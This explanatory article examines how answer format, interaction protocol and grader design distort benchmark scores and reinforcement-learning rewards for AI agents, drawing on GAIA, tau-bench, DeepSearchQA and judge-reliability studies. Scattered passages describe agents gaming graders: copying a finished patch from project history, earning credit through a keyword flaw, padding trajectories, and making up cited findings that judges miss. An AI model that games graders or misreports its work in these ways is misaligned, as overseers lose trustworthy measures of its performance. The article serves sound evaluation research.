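# How Output Format and Interaction Protocol Affect the Automated Grading of AI Agents

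## How an agent's run becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools such as web search, reads the results, and repeats this until it has an answer or has finished a job. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct answers or outcomes, and report the share of tasks each agent gets right. Checking every run by hand is slow and expensive, so most teams use an automated grader, which may be a short program or a second language model.

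A grader can score only the output it receives from a run, in the form it receives it. An agent can find the right answer and still lose the point because it wrote a unit after a number, or because the run hit a step limit before the agent submitted anything. Scores, rankings and training gains can therefore change without any change in the agent's ability to do the task.

### One question from start to score

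*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, each with a short answer that is easy to check. One of the hardest is about NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut, find the NASA astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. It must then give that person's last name and number of minutes in space. The correct answer is "White; 5876". Questions like this, which take many rounds of searching and reading, are called deep search questions.

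The run begins with the harness, the code around the model that gives it instructions and tools, runs its steps and collects its answer. GAIA's instructions tell the model to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER:" and then a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and strings no articles or abbreviations, unless the question asks for them. Mialon and colleagues wrote that models of GPT-4's level easily follow this format. Other harnesses use different formats. For example, *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a search agent to waste fewer steps, instructs the agent to put its final answer between a pair of answer tags.

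Next the model searches, which also requires a set format. The SlimSearcher agent has to write each tool call as a JSON object (a standard machine-readable notation) inside dedicated tags. To run Python, it must leave the arguments empty and put the code after the object. The harness treats a call written any other way as ordinary text and runs no search. The harness also determines how much the agent can read. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a search tool that returned five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens (word fragments). Adding a tool for opening whole documents raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 from 35.42 to 43.61 percent. The system's ability really improved even though the model had not changed, so a score always reflects the model and the harness together.

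A run may end because the agent has an answer or because it reaches a limit. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes agents that run for at most 100 iterations and are told to answer once they have filled the longest text they can handle. Agents reacted differently to being cut off, and at least one, WebWeaver, needed stronger instructions before it kept to the required output format. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), agents had to identify a single paper on the preprint server arXiv. The study's category "none" includes every final answer without an arXiv identifier, so it doesn't distinguish agents that openly gave up from agents that simply stopped.

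How the agent submits its answer also varies. In GAIA, the agent gives its answer in its last message. Harbor, a framework that packages benchmarks as tasks for agents, has a version of the DeepSearchQA benchmark that requires the agent to write its answer to answer.txt. If the agent prints the right answer on the screen but doesn't write the file, it presumably hasn't submitted an answer.

Next, a program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the model's text, for instance by taking whatever follows "FINAL ANSWER:". If the agent wrote "The astronaut was White, with 5876 minutes" but left out "FINAL ANSWER:", the extractor may return nothing or the wrong part of the text.

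Last, the grader compares the extracted answer with the key. GAIA's grader is a program, and the scoring code on Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the benchmark, shows exactly what it forgives. When the key is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer and tries to convert the rest. If that fails, it substitutes infinity. A further line of the code, also on Hugging Face, tests whether the result equals the key. Another GAIA question asks for the enrollment count of a clinical trial, and the key is 90. Working through the code by hand gives this:

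| Answer as written | Value after conversion | Marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90 | correct |
| 90 participants | infinity | wrong |
| about 90 | infinity | wrong |
| $90 | 90 | correct |

So the rule can err in both directions. "90 participants" is a better answer than "$90", and it fails.

The problem is worse for the astronaut question, which requires commas as thousands separators. An agent that follows this instruction writes "White; 5,876". The code treats any key containing a semicolon as a list and splits text at both commas and semicolons. The agent's answer becomes three pieces ("White", "5" and "876") and cannot match the two in the key, although an agent that ignored the instruction and wrote "White; 5876" would get the point.

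The harness then averages the results. GAIA's leaderboard shows the percentage of correct answers. The benchmark's authors averaged their own entries over several runs in the paper where possible, but posted only the best run on the leaderboard. By June 2026 the top entry on the test set scored 93.36 percent, with about twenty of the 300 questions marked wrong. If five of those were right answers in the wrong format, they would make up a quarter of the remaining errors.

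*Substance* is whether the answer is right or the task was done, regardless of form. In the example above, it is whether the agent named White as the astronaut and gave the time as 5,876 minutes. *Format* is how an answer is written, including tags, number style (such as the comma in "5,876"), length and layout. *Protocol* is the rules of interaction, such as Harbor's rule about the file. These rules cover how the agent calls tools, how a run ends, how the agent submits an answer, and how many turns or attempts it has.

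### What each kind of grader can see

GAIA-style string matching uses the least of an agent's run, comparing only one extracted string with one key. How much variation it tolerates depends on normalization, the clean-up applied before the comparison. Descriptions of GAIA's clean-up differ. *Memento* (2025), which presents a way to improve agents without retraining the model, lists capitals, punctuation, spacing and articles. The documentation for *evaluation.gaia.scorer*, part of All Hands' agent framework, mentions the first three but not articles. If the key were "Thames", the answer "the Thames" would pass under the first description and fail under the second. *Memento* objects that exact matching "overlooks the diversity of expression" and uses word overlap and a language-model evaluator for other datasets. OpenJarvis' *gaia exact* tries exact matching first and uses a language model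 as a fallback.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or a whole run. It usually receives the question, the agent's final response and the answer key. OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, works this way. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus from 830 of those questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and their accuracy measure follows BrowseComp's. The agent must give an explanation, an exact answer, and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent, each under its own label. The judge is instructed to extract the exact answer, or write "None" if there isn't one, and to look only for meaningful differences from the key. A number within a small margin of error passes, but any inconsistency or ambiguity is graded "no". Such a judge ought to accept "White, 5,876 minutes".

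The labels still matter, because the judge must record 100 if the response contains no confidence figure. Chen and colleagues use these figures to compute calibration error, the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, so an agent that omits the line counts as completely certain even when it is wrong. They did not report a calibration error for Search-R1, a model whose fixed output format has no place for a confidence figure. The answer keys can also be faulty. They removed 13 questions because the expected form of the answer was unclear or several answers were valid. One asked for the username of a story's author, but the key listed only one of the three credited usernames.

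DeepSearchQA adds a complication, because many of its keys are sets. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, wrote 900 questions such as which countries meet three conditions in World Bank data. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each expected item as found or missing and lists any extra ones. From these counts come precision P (the share of submitted items that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct items that the agent submitted), which combine into

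F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the answer key has four countries and the agent lists those four plus one more, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.89. The same answer scores 0 under the stricter measure that Gupta and colleagues also report, which requires exactly the right set. When a question has a single answer, adding another candidate makes the response wrong, so "Canberra or Sydney" fails. Wording doesn't affect the score, and order normally doesn't either.

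The judge has no access to the agent's search, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. The judge must also return valid JSON, and a misplaced quotation mark can leave a run without a grade.

Some judges instead read the trajectory, which is the full record of a run. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, include in it the plans, every tool call with its parameters and result, the reasoning in between, the final output, and side effects such as changed files. The judge checks this record against a rubric or a description of the expected behavior. This can catch problems that comparing final answers misses. Wattamwar and colleagues give the example of an agent that "fixes" a software bug by finding the finished patch in the project's public history. But these judges have no answer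 key. If the agent relied on a web page with the wrong flight time, the trajectory may look impeccable, and the judge must rely mostly on how convincing the record is.

Long research reports push graders in this direction because there is often no single answer key. *Mind2Web 2* has 130 browsing tasks that call for long answers with citations, and it uses an agent as the judge. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses two definitions of success. For deep search, the answer must match the reference after normalization, with some tolerance for formatting. For research reports, the graded criteria include readability, meaning clarity, organization and presentation, so a better-written report is supposed to score higher.

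A state-based grader ignores most of the text and compares the final state of a database or other environment with the correct state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied the idea to customer service. A language model plays a customer, the agent talks to it and operates a shop's or airline's database, and grading starts when the simulated customer issues a stop signal. The reward is a product,

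r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. A later paper, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), describes this check as a comparison of hashes, short fingerprints computed from the tables, so a nearly correct database counts the same as an untouched one.

The second factor again relies on string matching. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can do only one of these, and asks how much each option would save. The agent must make the right return, and its messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle and tells the customer she will save "about 54 dollars" gets zero. Yao and colleagues point out that the scoring can also be too lenient, since an agent that makes the return without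 asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and can still get full marks.

*τ-bench* also reports pass^k, the chance that all of k independent trials of a task succeed. For gpt-4o on the retail tasks, this fell from about 61 percent for one trial to about 25 percent for eight. With k set to eight, one slip of wording in any trial is enough to fail the task. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), offers more kinds of checks, including plain-language conditions on the conversation and a test of whether particular actions occurred. Each task can use a subset of them.

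### The judge is a setting

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different graders, because when the grader is a language model, somebody has to choose the model. Xie and colleagues graded GAIA with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, instead of GAIA's string-matching program. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for BrowseComp, while Chen and colleagues used gpt-4.1 for BrowseComp-Plus. For xbench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, Xie and colleagues inconsistently name Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader in one sentence and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the next. Their results table also takes the figures for closed systems from those systems' official reports, so neighboring rows may have different graders.

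DeepSearchQA has an official judge and several unofficial ones. NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* uses GPT-4o by default, though users can change the model in a configuration file. It gives 75 out of 100 points to an answer with every expected item plus some extras, and 0 to an empty response. The five-country answer above, already scored as 0.89 and as 0, would therefore get 75 here. EvalScope's *DeepSearchQA*, a version for a general evaluation toolkit, follows the official judging procedure but lets users choose the judge model. By default, it also stops the agent after 30 steps, a protocol setting that readers of the final score could easily miss. In the dataset description on Hugging Face, *deepsearchqa*, Google warns that a different judge model or grading prompt will likely change results by a statistically significant amount.

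### When form is part of the task

Some format requirements are part of the task because a program has to read the output. A tool call in broken JSON fails in deployment just as it fails on a benchmark, and an agent that must write a file for the next program in a chain has not finished until the file exists. But if a person will read the answer, "90 participants" is as good as "90", and a grader that rejects it penalizes a difference that does not matter to the reader.

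Benchmarks can be stricter or more lenient about format than a user would be. The DeepSearchQA question about countries asks for a comma-separated list with no additional text, perhaps because the person asking wants to paste it into a spreadsheet. The judge's prompt covers only whether the right countries are there, so an agent that adds three paragraphs of explanation can still get full marks. GAIA, by contrast, can fail an answer over a unit that would bother nobody. How strict a grader should be depends on who or what will use the output.

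### From score to training signal

Developers also use graders to train agents through reinforcement learning. They sample several attempts at a question, score them, and adjust the model to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Xie and colleagues sample eight attempts per question, subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divide by the standard deviation. Leaving aside the extra terms that reward efficiency, if two attempts score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, each success comes out at about +1.7, and each failure at about −0.6. The training step then applies an attempt's adjusted score to every token the model generated in that attempt, including search queries. If one of the six failed attempts searched well and found the right answer, but wrote it where the extractor did not look, training makes the good searches less likely along with the misplaced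 answer.

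## What a format-sensitive grader does to scores and gains, in theory

When a grader accepts only one form of answer, an agent can raise its score by solving more tasks, or by writing more of its solutions where the grader looks for them. A short equation keeps the two apart. Let c be the share of tasks the agent solves, r the share of its correct answers that the grader credits, and w the share of its wrong answers that the grader credits. The score is then

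S = c·r + (1 − c)·w.

With a perfect grader, r is 1, w is 0 and S equals c. Format and protocol rules tend to push r below 1. For example, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a search agent with a reward that was zero unless the run ended within ten turns with an answer between answer tags.

The equation comes from medical screening, where c is the share of people who have a disease and S the share who test positive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges, citing work by Rogan and Gladen from 1978, and rewrites it as a straight line:

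S = w + (r − w)·c.

Each extra point of c adds r − w points to the score. If r = 0.60 and w = 0, each point of real improvement raises the score by only 0.6 points, as long as r doesn't change.

### Splitting a gain

Suppose the grader never credits a wrong answer, so w = 0 and S = c·r. The table gives invented numbers for two versions of one agent and for a rival agent.

| Agent | Solved (c) | Credited when correct (r) | Score (S) |
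| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| New version | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.399 |
| Rival | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.350 |

From the old version to the new one the score rises by 15.9 points, although the agent solves only two more tasks in every hundred. To split the gain exactly, multiply each change by the average of the other quantity:

- solving more: 0.02 × 0.775 = 0.0155
- getting credit more often: 0.35 × 0.41 = 0.1435

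So about 1.6 points come from solving more tasks and about 14.4 from form (unrounded, 1.55 and 14.35). The averages are needed because the two changes interact. The newly solved tasks add 1.2 points at the old r and 1.9 at the new one, and using the midpoint divides the whole gain between the two changes.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) splits gains without estimating r. It grades both versions' outputs again with a lenient reader, which also accepts answers outside the required form. The strict gain equals the lenient gain plus the reduction in the gap between the strict and lenient scores. In the example, a lenient reader that made no mistakes would score the versions at 40 and 42 percent. The gap would shrink from 16 points to 2.1, which accounts for 13.9 points of the 15.9-point strict gain.

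In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) calls the part of the reported gain that disappears under the second reader the *format gain*, and the fraction it makes up the *format share*. The format share is 87 percent in this example, and it ranged from almost nothing to most of the gain in the trained models Lyu measured. The midpoint method gives 90 percent for the same numbers because it values the newly solved tasks at the average r instead of in full. Chang and colleagues stress that their split is an accounting identity. It cannot show what caused either part, and a single change in behavior, such as finishing before the step limit, could raise both c and r.

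### When the better agent ranks lower

The rival in the table solves eight more tasks per hundred than the new version but scores almost five points lower. With w = 0, the weaker agent scores higher whenever the ratio of its r to the stronger agent's r exceeds the ratio of the stronger agent's c to its own. Here those ratios are 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 and 0.50/0.42 = 1.19. The rival would need an r of about 0.80 to tie. If both agents had the same r, however low, they would be ranked correctly, so a harsh grader doesn't distort a ranking as long as it is equally harsh to every agent.

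Real judges can fail this condition. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two LLM judges mark answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, r − w was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The case shows that unequal treatment can reverse a ranking, but Fiedler did not trace the difference to format, so how often format is the reason remains unknown.

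If r and w are known, one can solve the equation backwards for the true share:

c = (S − w) / (r − w).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both rates estimated from a calibration set whose true labels are known. The correction recovers 0.399/0.95 = 0.42 for the new version. But a developer who measured r on the old version and reused it would get 0.399/0.60 = 0.665, and would report a gain of 26.5 points instead of the real 2. The same problem appears in Fiedler's biology data, where correcting both models with one shared set of error rates moved the estimated gap from −12.7 to −33.0 points under one judge and from −11.5 to −21.8 under the other.

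### One training step

The same grader does something further when its scores become rewards. Take again a group of eight attempts in which two score 1 and six score 0, and suppose that four are correct but two of those have the answer in the wrong place. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.433, and the adjusted scores, known as *advantages*, are:

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
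| 2 correct, right form | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct, wrong form | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.58 |

Training pushes down the two uncredited correct answers exactly as hard as the four wrong ones.

Correct answers still come out ahead on average, at +0.58 against −0.58 for wrong ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a general formula for this gap, (r − w) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the gap is 0.5/0.433, or about 1.15, compared with 2 for a perfect grader. They predict that the agent learns when r is greater than w, drifts when the two are equal, and gets worse when r is less than w. If a grader never credits a wrong answer, w is zero and r can't be less than w, so on this theory the grader's strictness slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

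Now suppose that two of the four wrong answers were also in the right form. Attempts in the right form then average +0.58, and attempts in the wrong form average −0.58. These match the averages for correct and wrong answers, so this step reinforces the right form as strongly as it reinforces correctness.

An agent should therefore lose formats the grader doesn't reward, even ones it used well before. Chang and colleagues tested something close to this by training Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a LaTeX box. Before training, the model put its answer after four hash signs in 95 percent of responses when asked to. After training, compliance with that request fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth.

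### Why gains from form come early and then stop

Even when formatting and search skills are reinforced equally within one group, they may not improve equally over a whole run. Formatting involves the same few tokens at the end of every attempt, so each question that produces a mix of credited and uncredited answers reinforces it again, and the improvement helps on all the other questions. Search skills carry over less. Learning to find an astronaut's selection group does little to help a model find a trial's enrollment count, although some habits, such as checking a second source, help with both.

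The gains from improving form are also limited. With w = 0, form can add at most c(1 − r), the share of answers that are correct but get no credit. That was 16 points for the old version in the table and is 2.1 for the new one. The pressure to change form also weakens as r rises. The chance that only one of two randomly picked correct answers gets credit is 2r(1 − r), which falls from 48 percent at r = 0.60 to about 10 percent at r = 0.95. Meanwhile, each newly solved task adds more to the score, 0.95 of a point instead of 0.60.

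An exception is an agent that almost never uses the required form, because training then has little to reinforce. If c is 0.40 and r is 0.05, only about 15 percent of groups of eight contain at least one credited answer, so the early rise would come late or not at all.

Several training runs fit the predicted order. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) trained a model to turn word problems into programs for a mathematical solver, with separate rewards for format and correctness. The format rewards rose and leveled off early, while correctness kept improving. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal features of a small model through 600 steps of training on mathematics. About 86 percent of the total strengthening of features came before step 50, mostly in features tied to formatting. Lyu also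 cites a report from Xiaomi's model team that the first steps of their training mainly taught the model to adapt to the answer extractor.

A curve that rises fast and flattens is weak evidence by itself, though. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes the same two stages but attributes part of the early learning to penalties on incorrect reasoning, which concern substance rather than form. The plateau that Du and colleagues first saw came from their training schedule, which kept shrinking the step size. When they resumed training for 2,000 more steps at a constant step size, accuracy under a lenient reader reached 40.8 percent, up from 30.0 percent for the untrained model. Distinguishing gains in form from gains in substance requires measuring them separately.

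### Where the assumptions fail

Since r counts only correct answers, S = c·r is exact whenever w is 0. But estimating r from the share of all runs that the grader can read can give the wrong value, because it assumes readability is independent of correctness. Suppose the grader can read 60 runs in 100, and 40 of the 100 are correct. Under independence, the score is 24, and fixing the format would add 16 points. But an agent that is failing at the task may keep going until it hits the step limit, so most unreadable runs may be wrong. If 36 of the 40 correct runs are readable, the score is 36, and fixing the format adds only 4 points.

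Du and colleagues tested the independence assumption by multiplying lenient accuracy by the share of outputs with a proper answer wrapper. The product stayed within 2.5 points of the strict score in all six conditions they compared. For the untrained model, however, the product was 2.5 percent and the strict score was 5.0 percent, so correct answers had the wrapper about twice as often as independence implies. Chance could explain this difference, since the 95 percent interval around the strict score was 2.3 to 10.5 percent. Lyu found a dependence that differs between trained and untrained models. In about a tenth of responses, LLM readers found an answer that Lyu's extractor had missed, and these answers were more often correct for the trained models.

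For agents, it is also unclear what counts as form. Under the training rules of Wan and colleagues, a malformed tool call ends the run immediately. The agent never finds the answer, so the equation counts the loss under c, even though a protocol error caused it. When they let the agent recover from such errors at test time, accuracy rose. Lenient grading of final answers would miss this effect.

With LLM judges, w, the rate at which a grader accepts wrong answers, also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, cites error rates for two graders on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones; an LLM grader rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. According to the equation, an agent that solves 40 percent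 of the problems would score about 36 percent with the rule-based checker and 54 percent with the LLM grader.

A constant w raises every score and makes real gains look smaller, but it can't create a gain on its own, as a rising w can. If c stays at 0.40 and r at 0.95 while a more confident style of writing raises w from 0.10 to 0.30, the score goes up by 12 points with no more tasks solved. At the start of this example, changes in form could add up to c(1 − r), or 2 points, from correct answers and up to (1 − c)(1 − w), or 54 points, from wrong ones.

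Gupta and Joshi give reasons to expect both rates to change. One grader working without an answer key rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones, so w was 0.32 for weak models and 0.83 for strong ones. It also rejected 49 percent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent on the easiest, so r would fall as an agent began to solve harder tasks. They hypothesize that these results extend to graders with an answer key.

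The prediction that noise only slows learning also requires errors to be random among correct answers and among wrong ones. Format errors aren't, because an agent can learn to avoid a rejection or trigger undeserved credit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built fixed error patterns into graders for a simple task and got delayed learning, plateaus and collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor r − w predicted these outcomes. In one case that Gupta and Joshi recount from the paper, the grader wrongly credited answers containing the word "python". Training against it left the model at 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate grader.

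## Controlled experiments that change the form and keep the substance

Real runs make it hard to tell whether a judge's error rates depend on how an agent writes, because agents that write differently usually differ in ability too. Researchers therefore take an answer or trajectory of known quality, change one feature, and give both versions to the judge.

In the astronaut question, adding blank lines around "White; 5876" leaves the answer correct, so the grade should stay the same. Changing 5876 to 5867 makes the answer wrong, so the grade should fall. A judge has to pass both tests, because it could ignore blank lines by accepting every answer, or catch every error by rejecting every answer. In the score equation, r varies with layout if the judge reacts to blank lines, and w is above zero if it accepts 5867.

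### Layout, length and paraphrase

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, that generates such tests for any LLM judge. The paper uses it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of written answers. PERSUADE contains school students' argumentative essays, which the judge scores from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to dangerous requests, which the judge mostly grades with a yes or no.

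Dev and colleagues picked about ten answers from each set and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them. Gemini 3 Pro checked that each rewrite had the intended effect, and people then reviewed the results. Three tests altered only the layout, changing the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines, or the indentation. Others paraphrased the answer, made it longer or shorter with the same content, or rewrote it to reverse the correct verdict. One test sent the same answer again unchanged. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

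| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (exact repeat) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout (mean of three tests) | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |
| Correct verdict reversed | not run | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes lower reliability more than semantic ones, except on FORTRESS. On both PERSUADE and HarmBench, judges did about 17 points worse after layout changes than after paraphrasing. If this holds generally, it matters for comparing agents, because each model formats its output differently. But most of the "semantic" changes were paraphrases, which keep the meaning. Only the reversal test really changed the meaning. Judges handled reversals better than layout changes on HarmBench, but much worse on FORTRESS.

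The first row of the table weakens the conclusion further. On PERSUADE, judges matched the expected score less often on exact repeats than on answers with a new layout, so there is no sign that layout did harm. On FORTRESS, layout lowered the match rate by about 5 points compared with exact repeats, and paraphrase lowered it by about 26. Layout had a clearly larger effect only on HarmBench, where it lowered the rate by about 13 points and paraphrase did not lower it. Even there the results are erratic. Llama 4 Maverick, which Dev and colleagues call the most reliable judge overall, matched the expected verdict on 38 percent of exact repeats and on 93 percent of answers after one of the layout changes. With so few answers per test, chance is a more likely explanation for that gap than extra white space.

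Measuring agreement with the expected score also confuses inaccuracy with sensitivity to layout. If the dataset gives an essay 4 and a judge gives it 3 both before and after the layout changes, the judge hasn't reacted to layout but still fails. This is probably common on a six-point scale, so the PERSUADE figures reflect the difficulty of matching an exact essay score more than the effect of white space.

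The reversal results are also worrying, because on FORTRESS the four judges averaged exactly half right, about what a judge would get by guessing between yes and no. Either the judges missed changes that should have flipped the verdict, or some of GPT-4o mini's rewrites didn't reverse as much as the two rounds of checking suggested.

### Edited agent transcripts

Dev and colleagues also edited transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that take an agent several steps to carry out. One language model planned the edits and another made them message by message, producing 16 transcripts that broke the grading rubric and 16 that satisfied it. People had to correct at least one message in 14 of the rubric-breaking transcripts, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with writing them.

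Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally accurate, each judging 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Opus missed five of the sixteen violations and wrongly flagged one good transcript, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four good transcripts. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two violations and wrongly flagged one good transcript. At these error rates, an agent that satisfies the rubric in half of its runs would score about 63 percent under Opus and 44 percent under Gemini.

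Dev and colleagues infer that a judge's performance on written answers doesn't carry over to agent transcripts. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it because the two halves of the study use different edits as well as different material. They ran no layout, length or paraphrase tests on the transcripts. They also changed one judge between the halves, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus because Sonnet's scores on AgentHarm often contradicted its own written reasoning.

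### Planted faults in research runs

REFLECT is a larger test of agents that search and then write reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) started with finished reports and runs by two open research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. A language model inserted one fault in each, changing only one step or passage. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was present in the edited version, absent from the original, and the only major one introduced. Of the resulting 472 pairs, 140 have faults in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

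The judge can score each version in a pair separately, compare the two directly, or pick the best from a group containing the original and several faulty versions. These methods match common uses of judges, such as filtering runs by score, training on preferences, and choosing among several attempts at the same question.

In the main experiment, fourteen judges scored whole runs or reports separately, and a judge was right only if it gave the original a higher score than the faulty version. The best results were 45.7 percent for reasoning faults (the open model GPT-OSS-120B), and 54.5 percent for tool use and 47.5 percent for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex). These rates aren't directly comparable with coin-flipping, because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B was right zero percent of the time on reasoning faults. Random scores would do better, so the model must have given the two versions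 the same score almost every time. In most cases, then, the judges probably failed to mark down the faulty version rather than preferring it.

How often they did depended on the fault:

| Planted fault | Pairs | GPT-5.4 (%) | Best judge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tool chosen | 11 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Bad tool arguments or irrelevant results | 67 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| Claim the retrieved sources don't support | 54 | 37.0 | 51.9 |
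| Evidence left out or made up in the reasoning | 71 | 33.8 | 38.0 |
| False or unsupported claims in the report | 83 | 33.7 | 51.8 |
| Poor writing in the report | 30 | 36.7 | 50.0 |

Judges did well when the fault was visible in a single tool call, though the 90.9 percent figure comes from only eleven pairs. They did badly when they had to compare a claim with its source. For a search agent, this is the more serious weakness, because an invented finding with a citation looks real until somebody opens the source.

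The last row is the closest REFLECT comes to testing form. The edits made the prose awkward, repetitive or wordy, and GPT-5.4 penalized this about as often as it penalized false or unsupported claims. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since readability is a fair thing to grade in a research report. REFLECT has no test in which the faulty report is better written than the sound one. Wang and colleagues avoided changing length and formatting in the other edits so that judges couldn't use either as a clue.

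Rating individual reasoning steps instead of the whole run raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 37.1 to 55.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. Part of this gain may come from the setup, since the benchmark records which step contains the fault and can show the judge that step. A team grading real runs would have to rate every step and handle any false alarms. Some faults are also easier to see in the whole run, such as a report that drifts off topic or an agent that keeps summarizing its results without changing its plan.

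Picking the original from a group with four to seven faulty versions was harder than scoring single pairs, especially for full trajectories. Some decline is unavoidable because the original has to beat every alternative. A judge that got half of the single pairs right, with independent errors, would put the original ahead of all four alternatives only about 6 percent of the time. Direct comparison with written reasoning gave the highest accuracies but cost more than most other methods.

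### Padded steps, invented tool calls and wrong arguments

REFLECT tests whether judges notice faults. A test of form also needs a version that looks more impressive without being better. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) includes one for agents, called step padding, which repeats steps the agent has already taken. The padded trajectory is longer but does nothing extra, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding apparent effort. Eight other edits damage a correct trajectory, for example by inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, changing an argument's value (such as reversing a word or shifting a number), swapping one tool for another, or cutting the run off halfway. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which separates a preference for the better trajectory from a preference for whichever came first.

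KC warns that judges may choose the "smoother-sounding trajectory" even when its tool arguments are wrong. This remains a hypothesis, because KC reports no results for any judge on trajectories, and its tool tasks are handmade demonstrations. Its results cover only ordinary text in four languages and one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5 percent) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25 percent). Order mattered more, with a swap of the two answers changing the verdict on 37 percent of the English items and 52 percent of the Swahili ones.

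*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports the kind of results that *BabelJudge* lacks. It simulates a customer-support desk where a scripted agent looks up orders and issues refunds. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs, producing 300 faulty trajectories alongside 100 clean ones. Four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, leave the agent's final reply unchanged.

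A Qwen2.5 judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults in those four types. The faults were not visible in the text it was given, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Its apparent detection rate therefore reflected only a tendency to flag certain kinds of reply, which could not have been discovered without the clean runs. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories and so "caught" nearly every fault.

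When the same Qwen model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, a gap of 100 percentage points between the two flag rates. Both seeing the steps and being told to check them contributed to this result. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap was 69 points.

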